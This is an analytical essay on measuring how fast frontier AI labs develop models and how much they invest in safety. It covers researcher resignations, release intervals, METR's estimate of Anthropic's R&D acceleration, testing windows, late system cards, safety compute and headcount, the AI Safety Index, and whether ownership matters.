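How much a resignation slows a lab through lost work is easy to estimate roughly. Let *s* be the share of the lab's yearly progress that depends on one researcher, and *k* the part of that work it loses over the first year while it finds and trains a replacement. The delay is

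365 × *s* × *k* days.

For an average member of a research staff of 1,000, *s* is 0.1%. If *k* is 50%, that person's resignation delays the lab by about four hours. Staying would slow the lab as much if it gave the same person a 1% chance of postponing a model by 18 days. If a star responsible for 2% of progress left, the lab would be delayed by nearly four days, which is equivalent to a 1% chance of a year's delay.

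Most researchers therefore can't slow a lab much by withdrawing their labour. Whether to stay or leave depends on whether managers listen to them while they stay and whether anyone outside listens when they go. Coxon's warning had an enormous audience, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but the hundredth resignation would not get the same attention. The effect of leaving is also different for a safety researcher than for someone in pretraining. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose some of its ability to find dangerous behaviour, and its next model might be less safe without coming out any later.

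Where researchers go after leaving a lab also matters. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, a rival, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety. Their departure created a lab with more interest in safety, but it also added a competitor at the frontier. A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot later made OpenAI hurry to release ChatGPT. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, dividing the same resources among more firms makes AI arrive sooner.

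There is little direct evidence that less worried people replace more worried ones, because no lab publishes what its recruits believe. Companies do replace one another in this way. When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude early in 2026 and the Defense Department cut its use of the model, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff also fits with worried people having left and others having taken their places, but it is one man's impression of two employers.

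OpenAI's pause in August makes it hard to believe that a lab stops caring about safety once its best-known safety researchers have left. OpenAI had lost more well-known safety researchers than Anthropic, yet it paused days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The comparison isn't a fair test of how losing those researchers affects a lab, because OpenAI had also had the worse incident. The people who remain may be worried too, and their managers know that they could also leave.

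Researchers have more leverage as a group than individually, because a lab can fill one job in a few months but can't fill several hundred at once when only a few thousand people have the skills. OpenAI's employees showed this in 2023, when Microsoft had promised a job to every one of them who wanted it. The 350 people who signed the July letter did not threaten to leave, and it is not clear where they would have gone, since any frontier lab able to hire them was in the same race.

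## Measuring release intervals, testing time and safety investment

Letters and resignations show what researchers want. If researchers or anyone else changed how a lab works, the change should show up in the time between its model releases, how long it tests its models, or how much it spends on safety. Release dates are public but easy to misread, and labs disclose very little about testing or safety spending.

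### Days between releases

The interval between releases depends on which models one counts, because a company can number its models however it likes. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but it released several strong models under other names during the first period, so these figures don't show that its pace more than doubled.

| Lab | Successive models | Days between releases |
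|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 (May 2025 to April 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (June to November 2026) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 (August to December 2025) | 97, 29 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro (March to November 2025) | 238 |
| xAI | Grok 3 and 4 (February to July 2025) | 142 |
| Meta | Llama 3 and 4 (April 2024 to April 2025) | 352 |

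Release intervals also depend on which dates and models are counted. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and declared it ready for general use in June. The gap before Gemini 3 Pro is 238 days if measured from March, but 154 if measured from June. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and, as Rojas notes, Haiku 5.5 between its last two Fable models, so its releases of any kind in that period were at most 23 days apart on average.

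Anthropic has released a new model in each line every 69 to 84 days since late 2025. Outside evaluators believe its models began to improve about twice as fast over roughly the same period. Each release apparently contained more progress than before, which can't be determined from release dates alone.

A lab can make faster progress while leaving longer gaps between releases. Suppose its best internal model improves by one point a month, and the lab releases it every three months. Progress then doubles to two points a month, but the lab starts waiting six months between releases to allow more testing. Outsiders see half as many launches and may conclude that the lab has slowed down, but its staff are using a model up to 12 points ahead of the public one, compared with up to three points before.

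Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days when the public got its safeguarded successor, Fable 5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same speed. That argument is much harder to sustain if the unreleased models are included.

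### METR's estimate of progress inside Anthropic

The best estimate of pace comes from METR, an independent testing organisation that worked inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

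The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a note on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, which estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is from the same set of results. In a simple version,

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

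where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. It scores 88% when *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2, 98.2% when it is 4 and 99.8% when it is 6. The last two steps are equally large improvements in capability, but one adds ten points to the score and the other less than two, which random variation could easily hide. This is one likely reason for the warning by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

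METR estimated the acceleration on this index at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 eight months later. At 1.9 times the speed, that ten-point gain would take a little over four months.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of the apparent acceleration was an error.

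Most of the evidence that METR found persuasive is also missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can check only part of the evidence for them.

Anthropic's public estimate in August, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, was less informative because it gave no exact figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Doubling was the company's own warning threshold, so readers needed the figure to judge whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from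 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July already had.

### Does faster progress mean more pressure?

The same researchers can make faster progress with better tools, even if they feel no more hurried and investors put no more pressure on them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI's help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

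The tools may have to be very good. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the implications. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Let *c* be the growth that comes from using more computing power to train models, and *s* the growth from better algorithms. Total growth is *c* + *s*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, growth from algorithms must rise to *c* + 2*s*, which is

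2 + *c*/*s*

times its old rate. That is three times if the two sources used to contribute equally, and two and a half if algorithms contributed twice as much.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do six to nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Both numbers are rough, and staff may well overestimate how much a tool helps them.

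At this speed, a delay also matters less than it used to. A lab that works twice as fast as before but stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it once made in 92 weeks. Rojas reports that Anthropic will continue smaller research projects during its delay, and that Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Averages across labs can also make growth appear to accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

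### Why chips and training loss are poor speedometers

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, but someone who estimated a lab's pace from the size of its training runs would have missed much of what happened in 2026. California's law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, so its definition may exclude some of the models that set the pace.

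He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested using it to help set shared limits. Pretraining loss is perplexity on another scale, and lower is again better. Kaplan's figures, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much pretraining loss leaves out.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
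|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o3 was far more capable because OpenAI had trained it with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that labs could shift their loss figures by changing their training data or the test format, and that a limit might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Each lab also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' curves but not their levels.

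### How long labs test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from several months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned launch, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, unless the tests had improved a great deal since then.

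OpenAI said that its testing had become more efficient, mainly through automation. This is a reasonable explanation for tests that a computer can run and score, but less so for tests in which an expert tries to think of a misuse that nobody has listed. The newspaper also reported complaints that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical.

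Other testers had more time. METR had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5 that summer. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a web page that tracks such indicators, lists the window for outside testers as 15 to 30 days and describes that as probably too short. The decline in testing time since GPT-4 is well supported, but there is no good evidence that it continued after the spring of 2025.

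Calendar time is a crude measure of testing effort. Three people working for three weeks put in nine person-weeks, while METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came to about 27 person-weeks and included access to internal data that ordinary testers never see. A long test also doesn't always mean that a lab is careful. OpenAI took longer over Astra because it had found something worrying, and a lab with a harmless model could reasonably finish sooner.

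The starting date is also hard to define, because labs keep training a model after it is good enough to use. For Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between the first internal use and the announcement of a limited release, but outsiders know only the launch date for most models.

### Missing and late safety reports

A lab normally publishes a report, often called a system card or model card, on a new model's risks and test results. In the first half of 2025 and shortly afterwards, labs published several of these reports late or not at all.

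| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, as an experiment | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | About six weeks later |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model, and Google exempted experimental releases. A late report doesn't prove that testing was late, since a lab may finish testing before release and then take weeks to write up the results. But customers were using these models before outsiders could see what the developers knew about them.

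Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Late reports should therefore become rarer, and lateness should become a less useful sign of haste, since a hurried developer can meet the deadline with a thin report.

### Computing power for safety

In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured", to be used over four years. This is still the best-known figure for safety investment, but Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power. Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI turned down the team's requests for more chips.

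Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing capacity would have shrunk quickly, because the promise was for a fixed amount, though it could sound like a fixed share. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant roughly the capacity of 2023, the team's fifth would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the company's 2025 capacity.

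Anthropic has published a measured figure for safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used 6% of the company's AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and that research led by AI used about 12%. The 6% covers only research computing, so if research took half of the company's chips, safety work would have used 3% of the total. The 6% is close to the 5% that Gan assumed for racing labs.

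Figures from one week may not be typical. The company also decides what counts as safety, and some work, such as stopping a model from deceiving its users, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures, and that the company expects them to change if labs coordinate on a slower pace.

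In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every lab log its computing jobs by purpose and publish the totals. They think a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capabilities research, but a 6% error could still hide an entire safety budget the size of Anthropic's.

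### Counting safety staff

Safety headcounts are even harder to find. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of future, more powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was one former employee's count, and it excluded staff working on the safety of current products, so OpenAI's total safety staff could have grown over the same period.

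In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run finished models, and Constantin reports that they included several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work. A hundred people would be just under 2% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn listed in July, though a much larger share of those who build models. Anthropic did not say how many people already worked on safety, so the move might have doubled that number or raised it by a fifth.

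Moving staff from capabilities to safety research affects pace less than one might expect. In Cotra's simple model, output grows with the square root of labour, so algorithmic progress slows by only about 5% if a lab loses a tenth of its capabilities researchers but keeps their chips. Similarly, doubling the safety staff without giving them more computing power would raise their output by about 41%. Senior people probably matter more than this, but moving staff has a much larger effect if chips move with them.

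### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and only Meta did better. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

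The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure that offsets competition (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It may be succeeding with some companies, but the grades measure what a company discloses at least as much as what it does. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places, averaging 1.83 out of 4.3, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. Answering is itself one of the indicators, as is endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Endorsement measures agreement with the institute more than safe engineering.

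The reviewers also chose their own weightings. They marked leading labs down for weakening their pledges to pause, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised. The evidence predates the pauses of August and November. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

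### What no lab publishes

No frontier lab regularly publishes:

- the date on which it finished training each model, and the launch date it first planned;
- how many days its own testers and outside testers had, and with which version;
- which tests it shortened or dropped;
- how much money it spends on safety, and how many people work on it;
- the share of its computing power that goes to safety, measured in the same way every quarter.

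Knowing the original launch date would do most to settle disputes like the one over GPT-4o's tests. Outsiders would struggle to estimate Google DeepMind's spending because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, it is unclear how much of the lab's computing supports Google's ordinary business.

### Does ownership make a difference?

If shareholders' impatience were the main pressure, listed companies should test less and spend less on safety than private ones. Founders whom nobody can outvote should be freer to do as they like, whether that means more safety work or less. Nobody can compare spending or testing directly, because a share of computing for safety is available from only one lab and testing times from only a handful of launches. The late reports of 2025 came from both private companies (OpenAI and xAI) and a listed one (Google). The safety index is the only measure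 that covers every lab, so it has to substitute for direct measures of spending and testing.

| Company | Ownership in early June 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, with a trust that elects directors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private, controlled by a foundation | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent, controlled by two founders | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed, controlled by its founder | 1.32 |
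| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent | 0.87 |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, controlled by its founder | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Private, controlled by its founder | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Private, with outside investors | 0.33 |

If xAI is counted as private, the listed companies average 1.27 and the private ones 1.28. SpaceX also went public in 2026, so xAI could instead be counted as listed, which makes the averages 1.15 and 1.44. The difference depends too much on how xAI is classified to support a conclusion about listed and private companies.

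The pattern is clearer among the five American labs, where the two with a trust or a foundation scored highest and the three that founders control scored lower. But if ownership had no bearing on the scores, those two labs would still take the top two places one time in ten. No ranking of these five labs could support the theory more strongly, so this comparison cannot meet the usual statistical standard of one in twenty. The two labs also differ from the others in ways unrelated to voting control. People who were already worried about AI founded both, and neither has an older business to protect.

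Following one company over time would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic measured its 6% figure for safety research four months before its shares began trading, and such pre-listing figures are rare. If the company publishes the same percentage, defined the same way, after a year on the stock market, outsiders could see whether it had fallen. The transfer of staff that began soon after the listing would still make the comparison less reliable.
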